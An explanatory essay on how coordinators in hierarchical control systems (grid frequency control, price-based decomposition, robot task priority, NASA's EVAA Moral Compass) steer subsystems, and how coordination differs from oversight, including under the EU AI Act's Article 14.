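# How coordinating components control subsystems in engineering and AI, and whether they provide oversight

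## What a coordinator does and what would count as oversight

Large engineered systems, such as power grids and chemical plants, usually divide control among several controllers. They consist of subsystems, each with its own task, and most subsystems have a local controller that acts on them directly, for example by opening a valve or feeding more steam to a turbine. A coordinator steers the local controllers by giving them goals, limits, prices or priorities, but does not act on the subsystems directly. Systems need a coordinator because their subsystems disturb each other when the output of one changes the conditions in which another has to work, an effect engineers call an interaction. Some AI systems now have the same structure, with one language model (an orchestrator) assigning parts of a task to other models.

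A coordinator may or may not also oversee the system beneath it. Frequency control on an electric grid is a good first example because its levels of control are old and easy to tell apart.

### How a grid holds its frequency

North America has four large grids, and in each the generators turn in step. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares each grid to a single large machine whose speed is the frequency, nominally 60 hertz (cycles per second). Frequency falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply and rises when they draw less. A generator's equipment can therefore detect a shortage anywhere on the grid from the speed of the generator's shaft, without receiving a message.

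Suppose a large power station fails. In the first seconds, energy stored in the spinning masses of the remaining generators flows into the grid and slows the fall. Then the governors act. A governor is the local controller of a generator, and it works much like cruise control in a car: when the speed drops, it feeds the turbine more. Engineers call the strength of this response droop. At a typical droop of 5%, a generator would go to full output for a frequency error of 3 Hz (5% of 60) and responds in proportion to smaller errors, so a fall of 0.1 Hz brings in about 3% of its capability. (This leaves aside a narrow band of error that governors ignore.)

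Under the proportional rule, governors supply extra output only while frequency is below 60 Hz. They can therefore stop the fall and hold frequency steady slightly below 60 Hz, but they can't bring it all the way back.

Automatic generation control (AGC), the coordinator in this example, restores frequency. It is software that belongs to a balancing authority, the organisation that matches supply to demand in one area. A data system polls frequency, generator outputs and the flows on lines to neighbouring areas, typically every two to six seconds. AGC uses these measurements to compute a single number for the area's imbalance. It then sends generators either pulses to raise or lower their output, or setpoints, which are target values, here in megawatts.

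NERC works through one event on the Texas grid, in which a 759 MW source dropped out and frequency settled 0.118 Hz low. Motors, which slow down with the frequency, drew about 178 MW less, and governors added about 581 MW. Together these covered the whole loss without a central command. AGC then has to call up 759 MW of replacement power so that frequency returns to 60 Hz and the governors can go back to where they were.

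Economic dispatch is slower still, and recalculates which stations should run and how much power each should produce to meet demand cheaply. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) lists it under tertiary control, which relieves AGC by rearranging the reserves. The time frames below are from NERC, which gives one for tertiary control as a whole and none for dispatch alone.

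| Level | Time frame | Measurements coming up | Commands going down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary control (governors) | 10–60 seconds, beginning within the first few | The generator's own speed | More or less energy to the turbine |
| Secondary control (AGC) | 1–10 minutes | Frequency, generator outputs, flows between areas | Raise and lower pulses, or setpoints in MW |
| Tertiary control (including economic dispatch) | 10 minutes to hours | Expected demand, remaining reserves | New plans for generators and reserves |
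| Time control | Hours | Accumulated clock error | A shifted frequency target |

Time control is the clearest example of steering by setpoint. If a grid runs 0.002 Hz fast, a clock that keeps time by the grid's frequency gains 1.2 seconds in ten hours. Once the error on the eastern grid reaches a threshold such as 10 seconds, a time monitor may ask every balancing authority to aim for 59.98 Hz for a while. This changes the target frequency for AGC across the grid, but the monitor doesn't control any generator directly.

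### Why the levels run at different speeds

The time frames in the table overlap very little, so engineers can design each level as though the other were constant. The governors have mostly finished responding by the time AGC acts, so AGC can treat a power station as delivering the output that AGC sets. Similarly, the setpoint hardly changes while a governor responds.

Without the gap, two controllers can overcorrect the same error. Suppose there is a shortage of 100 MW and one controller removes a fraction *g* of the remaining shortage at every step. Each step leaves a fraction 1 − *g*, so the error dies away for any *g* between 0 and 2. If a second, identical controller acts on the same error at the same speed, and neither adjusts for the other, the fraction left is 1 − 2*g*. At *g* = 1, one controller alone would eliminate the shortage in a single step, but the two together deliver 200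 MW and create a surplus of 100 MW. Both then cut back, the shortage returns, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. When *g* is above 1, the swings grow.

This leaves out the lags and limits of real generators. But NERC gives a related warning that faster response is not always better, because interaction can make resources "bounce" in opposite directions.

A slower level can also undo the work of a faster one. AGC's number, the area control error (ACE), is roughly

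ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10*B* × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where *B*, the bias, is a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. (The full formula also corrects for meter error.) Say a station fails in a neighbouring area and frequency drops by 0.1 Hz. Local governors add 50 MW, which flows across the border to help. If AGC used only the border flow, it would register 50 MW of unscheduled export and cut generation by 50 MW at the worst moment. With *B* = −50, the frequency term comes to −50 MW, ACE is zero, and AGC leaves the governors' contribution in place.

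That works only if *B* is about right. It is an estimate, based on past disturbances, of how the area's generators and customers respond to a change in frequency. If the bias is too small, AGC offsets part of that response, and early research that NERC cites found that it is better to set the bias too large than too small. So the coordinator still needs a decent model of the level below, even when the two run at different speeds.

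The levels differ in detail as well as speed. A governor responds to one shaft, while AGC reduces a whole area to one number calculated from a few readings. Those readings are slightly out of step with each other because the data system polls them in sequence, but they are good enough for balancing over minutes. Reducing the area to one number allows one program to balance a region, but it also means that AGC cannot detect a fault that leaves those readings unchanged.

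### Coordination, supervision, protection and oversight

A power grid keeps coordination and supervision fairly separate, though the two are easy to confuse. Coordination makes the parts fit together, as automatic generation control (AGC) does. Supervision forbids or redirects actions. For example, a rule that blocks a power sale because a line cannot carry the flow is supervision, even if it doesn't specify which station should run instead.

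Protection systems stop danger regardless of what the coordinator commands. On a grid, once frequency falls to a set value, relays disconnect predefined blocks of customers within seconds or fractions of a second to save the rest from a blackout. The relays operate without authorization from AGC, whatever caused the frequency to fall.

Oversight is the ability to see what a system does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. It covers the whole system, including the coordinator and the rules the coordinator follows. In North American grids, Reliability Coordinators oversee the balancing authorities and are responsible for the reliability of the wider grid area. Despite their name, their role is closer to oversight than to coordination.

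The history of one performance rule shows the difference between coordination and oversight. The industry used to grade balancing authorities partly on CPS2, which required the ten-minute average of ACE to stay within bounds. According to NERC, an authority that was far off in one direction for five minutes could make up for it by being equally far off in the other direction for the next five. For 10% of the month, ACE could be any size. An authority could thus score well with control actions that pushed frequency the wrong way. The industry eventually adopted a measure that takes frequency into account. Somebody had to look at the grid and conclude that the old target was wrong, because even a perfect coordinator would only have met that target more exactly.

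### Four conditions for oversight

A person or a component oversees a system only if four conditions hold.

1. The overseer sees what matters. A generator already near full output can do little when frequency falls, whatever its governor calls for. Someone who watches only present output and frequency will find nothing amiss until a station fails and the help does not come.
2. The overseer can tell good from bad. CPS2 is a failure of this condition. The figures could be complete and accurate, and the standard still rewarded the wrong thing.
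3. The overseer can intervene in time. In one example from the western grid, frequency reached its lowest point about 10 seconds after the loss of a generator. One polling cycle takes up two to six of those seconds, and a human dispatcher would barely have read the alarm.
4. The overseer does not fail together with what it oversees. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one fault disables several components that were meant to be independent. The time monitor avoids a small version of this by checking the grid's clock against the official time from the US standards institute. A second clock running off the same grid would have shared the error and raised no alarm.

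*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a different list of conditions for human overseers: enough causal power over the system, suitable epistemic access (roughly, being in a position to know what is going on), self-control, and fitting intentions. Epistemic access corresponds to seeing what matters, and causal power corresponds to intervening, provided it can take effect soon enough. Self-control and fitting intentions have no exact counterpart among the four conditions above, but they cover cases those conditions miss, such as an operator who recognises a bad situation but keeps the plant running to meet a quota. The paper's list has no separate item for independence. That omission matters little when a person has a direct view of a simple machine, but it matters a great deal when the overseer is itself a machine or gets all its information from the machine it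 is supposed to check.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has put part of this into law. Article 14 of its AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that the people who carry out oversight be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
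- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

The article is fairly demanding about what overseers must be able to see. For judging what they see, it supplies a broad standard (prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights) and a warning about automation bias. It grants real powers to intervene but doesn't specify how fast they must work. A stop button could meet the wording on intervention and still act too late for a system that does its damage in ten seconds, although a court might interpret the general requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" to include speed.

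Independence gets the least attention. The warning about automation bias is related, since a person who copies the machine's answer will be wrong whenever the machine is. The only firm rule covers remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

A coordinator has a safe state to halt in only if its subsystems can function without it. If AGC halts, the governors keep working and hold frequency near its target for a while, but if the generators halt, customers lose power.

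The Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

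The same regulation changes the definition of "safety components", which is used to decide whether some AI systems count as high-risk. An AI system intended solely to optimise performance does not fulfil a safety function, but it can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. On that wording, a dispatch program that only looks for the cheapest mix of power stations has no safety function, yet could fall under the rules because of the consequences of its failure. Considering those consequences as well as the system's purpose seems right for coordinators, whose stated purpose is usually efficiency.

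Legal powers alone may not make oversight effective. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on AI systems that interact directly with people, accepts that human oversight is a necessary safeguard, but argues that the Act's version rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgment and what overseers can know. It warns that such oversight could remain an "illusion of control".

### Easier, or only elsewhere?

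The Texas event illustrates the basic disagreement about coordinators. One side says that a coordinator makes control easier, because modest controllers can handle a large problem once it is divided into pieces. Nobody had to work out how every turbine and motor in Texas should respond to the loss of 759 MW. Each governor needed only the speed of its own shaft, and AGC needed one number and had minutes to act on it.

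The other side says that the difficulty has only moved to the coordinator. The governors could help because some generators had spare capacity, and somebody had to decide beforehand how much to hold back. Somebody also had to estimate the bias and choose a performance measure that does not reward pushing frequency the wrong way. On this view, these were always the hard questions, and a wrong answer to any of them now affects every subsystem at once.

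## The case that a coordinator makes a large control problem smaller

The mathematical case for coordinators dates from the late 1960s. Mihajlo Mesarovic, Donald Macko and Yasuhiko Takahara, at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to know when engineers can split a large control problem into pieces and still reach the best overall solution. Engineers were already building multilevel systems, but "without any theoretical support", the three wrote. Their answer opens IFAC's *Control of Large Scale Systems* (1969), a volume of papers from a Warsaw congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control. A book followed, *Theory of hierarchical, multilevel, systems* (1970). IEEE's *Multilevel systems*, an undated overview, describes their framework as still the conceptual basis of hierarchical control in industry and power systems.

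### The law of consistency

The overall problem is to find the controls that minimise the cost of the whole system, which is the problem a single controller in charge of everything would face. Each local controller has a smaller problem that covers only its own subsystem and its own cost. Solving these local problems separately usually doesn't solve the overall problem, because they leave out the interactions between subsystems and the local costs often conflict with the total cost.

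In the theory, the coordinator therefore adjusts parameters, such as forecasts or prices, that slightly change the local problems. The coordinator's task is to find the right setting.

The law of consistency requires that whenever the local solutions solve the coordinator's problem, they also solve the overall problem. If a design satisfies this law, the coordinator can work on its own problem and ignore the overall one.

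A designer can trivially obey the law by making the coordinator's problem identical to the overall problem, but then the coordinator does all the work and the local controllers merely carry out its orders. Mesarovic and his co-authors suggested that the skill in designing such a system lies in finding a coordinator's problem that obeys the law and is considerably simpler than the overall problem. They had no general method for finding one, but they proposed two strategies, interaction prediction and interaction balance, and worked out when each would succeed.

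### Forecasting the interactions

Interaction prediction works as follows.

1. The coordinator forecasts the input that each subsystem will receive from the others.
2. Each local controller takes its forecast as a fixed number and finds its cheapest control.
3. The coordinator compares the forecasts with the inputs that these controls actually produce.
4. It corrects the forecasts, and the cycle repeats until they match.

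The coordinator only has to drive an error to zero, much as AGC does with the area control error.

A small example from the 1969 paper can test this. Two subsystems have controls m₁ and m₂, outputs y₁ and y₂, and inputs u₁ and u₂ that come from each other:

y₁ = 2m₁ + u₁ and y₂ = 2m₂ − u₂, where u₁ = y₂ and u₂ = y₁

total cost = m₁² + (y₁ − 1)² + m₂² + (y₂ − 1)²

So both outputs should be near 1, and control effort adds to the cost. The second output raises the first, and the first lowers the second. Substituting these links gives y₁ = m₁ + m₂ and y₂ = m₂ − m₁, which lets the problem be solved in one piece. The cost is lowest at m₁ = 0 and m₂ = 2/3, where both outputs and the total cost equal 2/3.

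With interaction prediction, the forecasts settle at u₁ = 8/13 and u₂ = 12/13 and are exactly right, but the total cost is 10/13, about 15% above the minimum. This happens because controller 1 minimizes only its own cost. It sets m₁ to 2/13 to raise y₁, when the best value of m₁ is zero, and the higher y₁ increases subsystem 2's cost.

In the 1969 paper, a coordination principle is applicable if zero error guarantees the overall optimum. With these local costs, interaction prediction is not applicable, however good the forecasts are. A system is coordinable if the principle is applicable and some setting of the parameters brings the error to zero.

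### Pricing the interactions

Under interaction balance, each local controller chooses both its control and the input it requests from other subsystems. The coordinator assigns a Lagrange multiplier to each link and adjusts the multipliers until the requested inputs match the actual inputs.

In the example, only the link u₂ = y₁ needs a price, *b*. Controller 1 adds −*b*y₁ to its cost, and controller 2 adds *b*u₂ to its own. When u₂ equals y₁, the two terms cancel and the total cost is unchanged.

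Controller 1 can now choose its input freely, so it sets its effort m₁ to 0 and plans an output of y₁ = 1 + *b*/2. Substituting 2m₂ − y₂ for u₂ makes controller 2's cost m₂² + 2*b*m₂ + (y₂ − 1)² − *b*y₂. This is lowest at m₂ = −*b* and y₂ = 1 + *b*/2, so controller 2 requests u₂ = −1 − 5*b*/2. The coordinator receives the planned y₁ and the requested u₂, adds 0.2(u₂ − y₁) to the price, and sends out the new price.

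| Round | Price *b* | Planned y₁ | Requested u₂ | Gap u₂ − y₁ | Total cost if applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.88 |
| 3 | −0.56 | 0.72 | 0.4 | −0.32 | 0.701 |
| 4 | −0.624 | 0.688 | 0.56 | −0.128 | 0.672 |
| Limit | −2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

At a price of zero, each controller's predicted cost is zero, but their combined cost would actually be 2, because each control is calculated for an input that the other subsystem won't deliver. The negative price works like a pollution charge that controller 1 pays to controller 2 for output that burdens subsystem 2. At a price of −2/3, the controls are (0, 2/3), which is the overall optimum. The other link balances in every round without a price, because controller 2 plans to supply exactly the 1 + *b*/2 that controller 1 requests.

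The coordinator received two numbers per round and sent back one, without using the subsystems' cost functions or equations. Its calculation would be the same subtraction and multiplication even if each subsystem had a thousand internal variables.

The coordinator did need a suitable step size. Here the gap changes by 3 for every change of 1 in the price, so with a step of 0.2, each round leaves 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4 of the previous price error. With a step above 2/3, the error grows each round because the coordinator overcorrects, as two controllers do when both respond fully to the same power shortage. The designer therefore has to know roughly how strongly the subsystems react to a price.

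The worked example differs from the IFAC paper in two details. The paper compares each request with the input that would occur if the controllers applied their controls, while the table compares it with the neighbour's plan. Both differences reach zero at the same price, but comparing plans lets the controllers complete the exchange before anything happens in the plant. The paper also applies its price to the squares of u₂ and y₁, and prints −1/2 as the final parameter. That value formally yields the right controls, but the paper contains an error: controller 2's cost then has no minimum, because raising m₂ and u₂ together lowers it without limit. The worked example uses a plain price, which avoids this problem.

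In the same volume, R. Kulikowski described a scheme in which the coordinator allots each subsystem an amount of a shared resource. Each local controller finds its best plan for that amount and reports a price, which is how much a little more of the resource would be worth. The coordinator shifts the resource towards the subsystems that value it most. Kulikowski proved that the local calculation produces this marginal value as a by-product, so here too the coordinator does not need the formula relating a subsystem's allotment to its performance. His worked application was a power system with hydroelectric and thermal stations, where water used now is not available later.

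### When prices are enough

Mesarovic and his co-authors proved, in a series of theorems about interaction balance, that any price that closes the gap gives the overall optimum if the total cost is the sum of the local costs and the charges cancel whenever the links balance. A more general version requires only that the total never falls when a local cost rises.

This works only if such a price exists. One theorem guarantees that it does if every local problem has a single best answer and, at some price, the minimum local costs add up to the minimum overall cost. The second condition is hard to check in advance, so further theorems replace it with properties of the problem itself, mainly strict convexity, which means roughly that each local cost is bowl-shaped with one lowest point. The controls and inputs must also have limits, and the charges must be plain prices. The paper shows that linear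 dynamic systems with quadratic costs and bounded controls, a standard model in control engineering, meet these conditions.

These theorems give sufficient conditions, so a system that fails them may still be coordinable. Later that year, *Coordinability of dynamic systems* (Takahara and Mesarovic, 1969) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for one class of dynamic systems.

Convexity fails in some ordinary cases, such as a power station that must either run above a minimum output or shut down, and for some nonconvex problems no price works.

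### Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition

Optimisation specialists call the price method dual decomposition because the prices are dual variables. One drawback is that the local plans may not be compatible until the calculation finishes, so the coordinator may not have a workable overall plan if it has to stop early.

Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, published in 1960, avoids this by keeping the earlier plans and mixing them. It applies to linear programs, problems in which costs and limits are proportional to the quantities. For example, two power stations might together have to supply 100 MW. Station A can produce up to 60 MW at €20 per megawatt-hour, station B can produce up to 80 MW at €30, and each missing megawatt-hour costs €50.

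1. The coordinator announces a price of zero, and both stations offer nothing. The whole 100 MW is missing, so one more megawatt-hour would be worth €50.
2. The coordinator announces €50. Both stations offer their full output, A 60 MW and B 80 MW.
3. The coordinator looks for the cheapest mix of all the plans so far. It takes A's full plan and an equal mix of B's two plans (0 and 80 MW), which gives 60 + 40 = 100 MW. The value of one more megawatt-hour is now €30, B's cost.
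4. The coordinator announces €30. Neither station has a plan that would improve the mix, and the procedure ends.

The coordinator received the output and cost of each plan but did not need the stations' internal limits. The method always finishes because a linear program has a finite number of corner solutions for the stations to submit. Once the coordinator has a workable mix of plans, each later round produces one at least as good.

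At €30, station B breaks even at any output between 0 and 80 MW, so it lacks the single best output that the 1969 theorem requires. The coordinator has to tell it to produce 40 MW, because the price alone doesn't determine its output.

### Danish power stations and a Norwegian gas plant

Engineers combined Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition with model predictive control for a group of power stations in western Denmark. A predictive controller uses a model to plan ahead, carries out the first step of the plan, takes new measurements and plans again. In hierarchical predictive control, a coordinator directs several such controllers or is one itself.

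The energy company DONG's existing power station controller had so many special rules that a change in one place could have unforeseen effects elsewhere. *Hierarchical model-based predictive control of a power plant portfolio* (Edlund, Bendtsen and Jørgensen, 2011) presents a replacement with a separate module for each boiler unit, containing that unit's model, limits and fuel costs. A coordinator sends prices to the modules and combines the units' plans so that total production follows the schedule. It repeats this every five seconds, planning about two minutes ahead.

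They tested the design in simulation against DONG's actual control software, using data from 15 days of operation. With realistic noise, the new controller earned €106,140 and the old one €100,628, a gain of 5.5%. Its average error was smaller (0.32 MW against 1.78 MW), though its output varied more around the average. In some periods it fell short of the schedule because it kept capacity in reserve for frequency emergencies.

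The 5.5% is evidence for predictive planning rather than for splitting the problem, since a single central program would reach the same optimum. Splitting affects the computing time. With two stations, the split version was slower, taking 3,154 seconds to simulate 25 hours against 2,191 for the central version. With three stations it was slightly faster, and with four it took 3,956 seconds against 6,506. Going from two stations to four therefore roughly tripled the central version's time but added only about a quarter to the split version's. Four stations is still a small system, but *A Dantzig-Wolfe Decomposition Algorithm for Linear Economic Model Predictive Control* (Sokoler, Standardi and colleagues, 2014) reports simulations of large power-dispatch problems in which its version of the method compared favourably with leading general-purpose solvers.

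A coordinator was tested on a live plant at Kårstø in Norway, which receives gas and condensate from more than 30 offshore fields. If the plant cannot take all of it, some fields have to cut production. The operators wanted the highest total flow, but the bottleneck kept moving from one part of the plant to another. Aske, Strand and Skogestad present the method in *Coordinator MPC for maximizing plant throughput* (2008) and describe the tests in *Industrial Implementation of a Coordinator MPC for Maximizing Throughput*.

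Twelve distillation columns already had their own predictive controllers. Each controller now also calculates how much more feed its column could take before breaking a limit on purity or pressure. It sends that figure to the coordinator, with one flag for whether the figure is valid and another for whether the controller is on. The coordinator adjusts six flows through the plant and receives no other information about the inside of a column. If a column's figure is invalid, the coordinator stops adjusting the flows that depend on it and keeps adjusting the rest.

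During a test in February 2008, the coordinator raised one feed until the pressure in the supply pipeline reached its lower limit. When a column that separates butane filled up, the coordinator sent more of the flow to a parallel part of the plant. It did this too aggressively, causing oscillations, until the engineers almost doubled one of the gains in its model. Kårstø is good evidence that a coordinator can run a real plant on a few numbers per subsystem, but the coordinator was not yet fully in service, and Aske and colleagues give no figure for the extra throughput.

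### Splitting a problem by time

Coordinators can also divide a problem by time. Findeisen (1978), in *Hierarchical Control Systems*, gives the example of a water supply with many reservoirs. The top level plans a whole year but includes only the large reservoirs. Its plan sets how much water should be in store at the end of the first month. A middle level plans that month in more detail and sets a target for the end of the first day. The lowest level covers every reservoir, but only for that day. The middle level then plans again from the amounts of water actually in store.

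In a made-up example, a daily plan for 100 reservoirs over a year contains 36,500 outflow decisions. Suppose instead that the top level plans 5 large reservoirs month by month for a year, the middle level plans 25 reservoirs day by day for 30 days, and the lowest level plans all 100 for one day. That makes 60 + 750 + 100 = 910 decisions at the start, although the lower levels have to repeat their planning during the year.

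A coordinator makes the problem smaller only by using a simplified model. Findeisen points out that if the top level used the full model, it would work out every outflow itself and the lower levels would only repeat its calculations. This would again be the trivial solution to the law of consistency. But a yearly plan that ignores the small reservoirs can set a target that the full system would reach only at unnecessary cost.

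A control problem can be split by time and by subsystem at once. According to *Multilevel Structures for On-Line Dynamic Control* (1977), also by Findeisen, price coordination leaves local controllers fairly autonomous, and each repeatedly solves short-horizon problems. Newer designs add further levels. *Hierarchical Control for Smart Grids* (Trangbaek, Bendtsen and Stoustrup, 2011) describes a layer of "aggregators" between the top controller and a large number of electricity consumers, which reduces the computing and communication that the top controller needs.

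### Why large systems often come apart easily

The best-known explanation of why so many real systems divide well into subsystems comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions within each subsystem are much stronger than those between subsystems, though the weak ones still matter in the long run.

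He illustrates this with a building that has thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room soon even out, while the rooms take far longer to reach a common temperature. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. Over a longer period the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures, so one number per room is enough. This property justifies both separate local controllers and a slow coordinator that works with summaries.

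In the two-subsystem example, weaker links greatly reduce the loss from leaving out prices. With full-strength links, correct forecasts without prices led to a total cost 15% above the optimum. If only a tenth of each output reaches the other subsystem, so that u₁ = 0.1y₂ and u₂ = 0.1y₁, the excess falls to about 0.16%, which is roughly a hundred times smaller. A designer could reasonably leave out the prices in that case.

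Near-decomposability is a property of the system, and a coordinator can't create it. Designers can help by drawing subsystem boundaries where few strong interactions cross them. But a boundary that works well in normal operation may work poorly during a disturbance that strengthens usually weak interactions.

### When local controllers report wrong figures

A coordinator without access to the cost functions has to rely on what the local controllers report. Suppose controller 2 in the price example calculates with a control cost of 2m₂² instead of its true cost, m₂². The price then settles at −1 instead of −2/3, and m₂ falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Subsystem 2's true cost, after the payment it receives, drops from 1/9 to zero, while the total cost of the system rises from 2/3 to 3/4. The coordinator cannot detect the false cost, because every request still matches the flow that occurs.

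I don't think this sinks the case for coordinators.

When a plant has a single owner, the payments are only numbers in the software, so a local controller gains nothing by overstating its costs. All the Danish stations in the simulated scheme belonged to one company. A subsystem also gains less from misreporting when many subsystems share a link, because no single one can change the price much.

Honest mistakes are the more likely problem in such plants, and they can do the same damage. At Kårstø, the capacity estimate for one column was poor at first. The engineers noticed this by comparing the model's predictions with measurements. About ten minutes after they corrected the model, the estimate was close to zero. Aske and colleagues warn that overestimates make the flows oscillate, because the plant's long delays mean the error takes hours to show. Comparing predictions with measurements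 can catch a wrong capacity, because capacity is a physical quantity, but not a wrong cost figure like controller 2's, which somebody has to check directly.

Subsystems with different owners have a reason to misreport. The standard remedy in economics is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the cost its presence imposes on the others. Under its assumptions, no participant can gain by misreporting. But the coordinator then has to collect full cost functions and solve the overall problem again with each participant left out in turn, which gives up much of the reduction in work that made a coordinator attractive.

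## How a coordinator decides which subsystem comes first

A coordinator can use prices to settle conflicts over quantities, because it can give each subsystem a little less than it requests. But an aircraft that has to turn right to miss another aircraft and left to miss a hillside can't do a little of both, so the coordinator has to decide which request comes first. Engineers mostly use one of four schemes: a fixed ranking, a strict ranking in which lower tasks get only the freedom that higher tasks leave unused, a weighted sum, or a ranking by consequence.

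### Fixed rank

The simplest scheme is to rank the subsystems in advance. When two make incompatible requests, the higher-ranked one gets control and the other gets none. PX4, open-source autopilot software for drones, ranks nearby air traffic this way. According to PX4's *Detect and Avoid*, the more severe conflict comes first, and if two are equally severe, the closer aircraft comes first.

An engineer can read a fixed ranking off a page and check it, and a computer can apply it almost instantly. But the ranking stays the same however much is at stake. If "stay inside the permitted area" ranks above "save the aircraft", a drone will crash rather than cross the boundary by a metre over an empty field. The subsystem that wins also gets control of the whole machine, even when it needs only part of it.

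### Strict ranking and the freedom left over

Robot arms often have more joints than a task needs. A person can hold a full cup still while moving the elbow, and a robot with a spare joint can do the same. Since the 1980s, roboticists have used this extra freedom of movement to run several tasks at once in strict order of priority. A lower-priority task never disturbs a higher one, but may use whatever freedom the higher one leaves.

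For two tasks, the joint speeds are

q̇ = J₁⁺ẋ₁ + N₁(J₂N₁)⁺(ẋ₂ − J₂J₁⁺ẋ₁), where N₁ = I − J₁⁺J₁

Here q̇ is the list of joint speeds, and ẋ₁ and ẋ₂ are the speeds that the two tasks require. The matrix J₁ converts joint speeds into the speed relevant to task 1, such as the hand's, and J₂ does the same for task 2. J₁⁺, the pseudoinverse of J₁, converts a task 1 speed back into the smallest joint speeds that produce it. I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. N₁ is the null-space projection, which removes the part of any joint motion that would affect task 1.

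The first term carries out task 1. The last bracket is the part of task 2 that this leaves undone, and the rest of the second term does as much of that part as possible without affecting task 1.

Suppose a robot has two joints, and task 1 requires their speeds to add up to 1. The smallest speeds that achieve this are 0.5 and 0.5. Task 1 still leaves the robot free to speed up one joint by exactly as much as it slows down the other. If task 2 requires joint 1 to stand still, the second term subtracts 0.5 from joint 1's speed and adds 0.5 to joint 2's. The speeds become 0 and 1, which satisfies both tasks.

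Now suppose task 2 requires a combined speed of 0. No motion in the leftover freedom changes the combined speed, so J₂N₁ is zero and the second term vanishes. The joints keep turning at 0.5 each, which produces the combined speed of 1 that task 1 requires, so task 2 misses its target completely.

With a weighted sum, the coordinator would instead resolve the same conflict by choosing the combined speed *s* that minimises w₁(*s* − 1)² + w₂*s*², where the weights w₁ and w₂ express how much each task matters. This gives *s* = w₁/(w₁ + w₂).

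| Scheme | Combined speed | Task 1 misses by | Task 2 misses by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking, task 1 first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weights 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Strict ranking works well when tasks are compatible or flatly contradict each other, but badly when they almost contradict each other. Suppose task 2 requires q̇₁ + 1.01q̇₂ = 0. The formula now finds a solution to both tasks, with joint speeds of 101 and −100, so the two joints would move very fast in opposite directions just to satisfy the less important task. Designers therefore usually add a damping term, which keeps the speeds moderate by allowing some error in task 2.

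### When a compromise is worse than either choice

Weighted sums suit conflicts where partly meeting each goal is still useful. A building's heating controller, for instance, can let a room get slightly cool to lower the bill slightly. In the robot example, however, equal weights satisfy neither task.

Compromising between conflicting commands can be fatal in flight. If one safety function commands a 30-degree left turn and another a 30-degree right turn, their average is straight ahead, which may not avoid any hazard.

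Weights are also hard to choose. In a sum of squared errors, changing one error from metres to feet makes its term almost eleven times as large, so the right weight depends on the units. Many small weights can also outweigh a large one. Suppose a task with weight 9 requires a combined speed of 1, and ten minor tasks with weight 1 each require it to be 0. The result is 9/19, or about 0.47, so the important task gets less than half the speed it requires. Under strict ranking, minor tasks could not reduce that speed, however many there were.

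### NASA's Moral Compass

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), software for aircraft that fly with little or no help from a pilot, ranks subsystems by consequence, but it started out with something closer to a fixed ranking. NASA's *Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture Project*, a record of work in 2011 and 2012, describes a hierarchy in which predictable safety functions have authority over software that learns. On a small four-rotor helicopter, these functions limited flight decisions when a collision with the ground was imminent.

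That hierarchy determines which takes priority when a safety function conflicts with the software flying the mission, but not when two safety functions conflict with each other.

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system performs a single safety function. It takes control at the last possible moment, flies the aircraft clear of the ground and returns control to the pilot. NASA credits it with saving 11 pilots. EVAA adapts this system to other aircraft and adds monitors, each for one kind of danger. One detects other aircraft, another detects the edge of the permitted area (the geofence), and a forced landing system guides an aircraft that cannot keep flying to a safe landing site.

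Loyd Hook, a professor at the University of Tulsa, and Mark Skoog, who led the project at NASA, describe how the monitors compete for control in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. When a monitor predicts that the aircraft will cross its safety boundary, it uses written "rules of behavior" to obtain a consequence, a rating of what will happen if the monitor does not get control. It sends this rating and the type of manoeuvre it needs to a central function, the Moral Compass, which gives control to the monitor with the highest consequence. A "command coupler" then translates the manoeuvre into commands for the autopilot.

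The Moral Compass only picks the highest rating, and the rules alone determine what counts as worse, as Skoog explains in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, the rules put people before property and property before the mission. In some circumstances, EVAA may sacrifice an unpiloted aircraft to protect a piloted one. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* accordingly classes air collisions as loss of life and ground collisions as loss of property.

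Suppose a drone is following its route along a valley. A hillside rises on its right, and a light aircraft with a pilot on board approaches from the left.

1. The air collision monitor predicts both flight paths and finds that only an immediate right turn will keep the aircraft apart. The ground collision monitor finds that only a left turn will clear the hillside.
2. Each monitor obtains its consequence from the rules. For the air monitor it is loss of life, and for the ground monitor it is loss of property.
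3. The Moral Compass receives both requests and gives control to the air monitor.
4. The coupler passes the right turn to the autopilot, and the drone turns towards the hillside.
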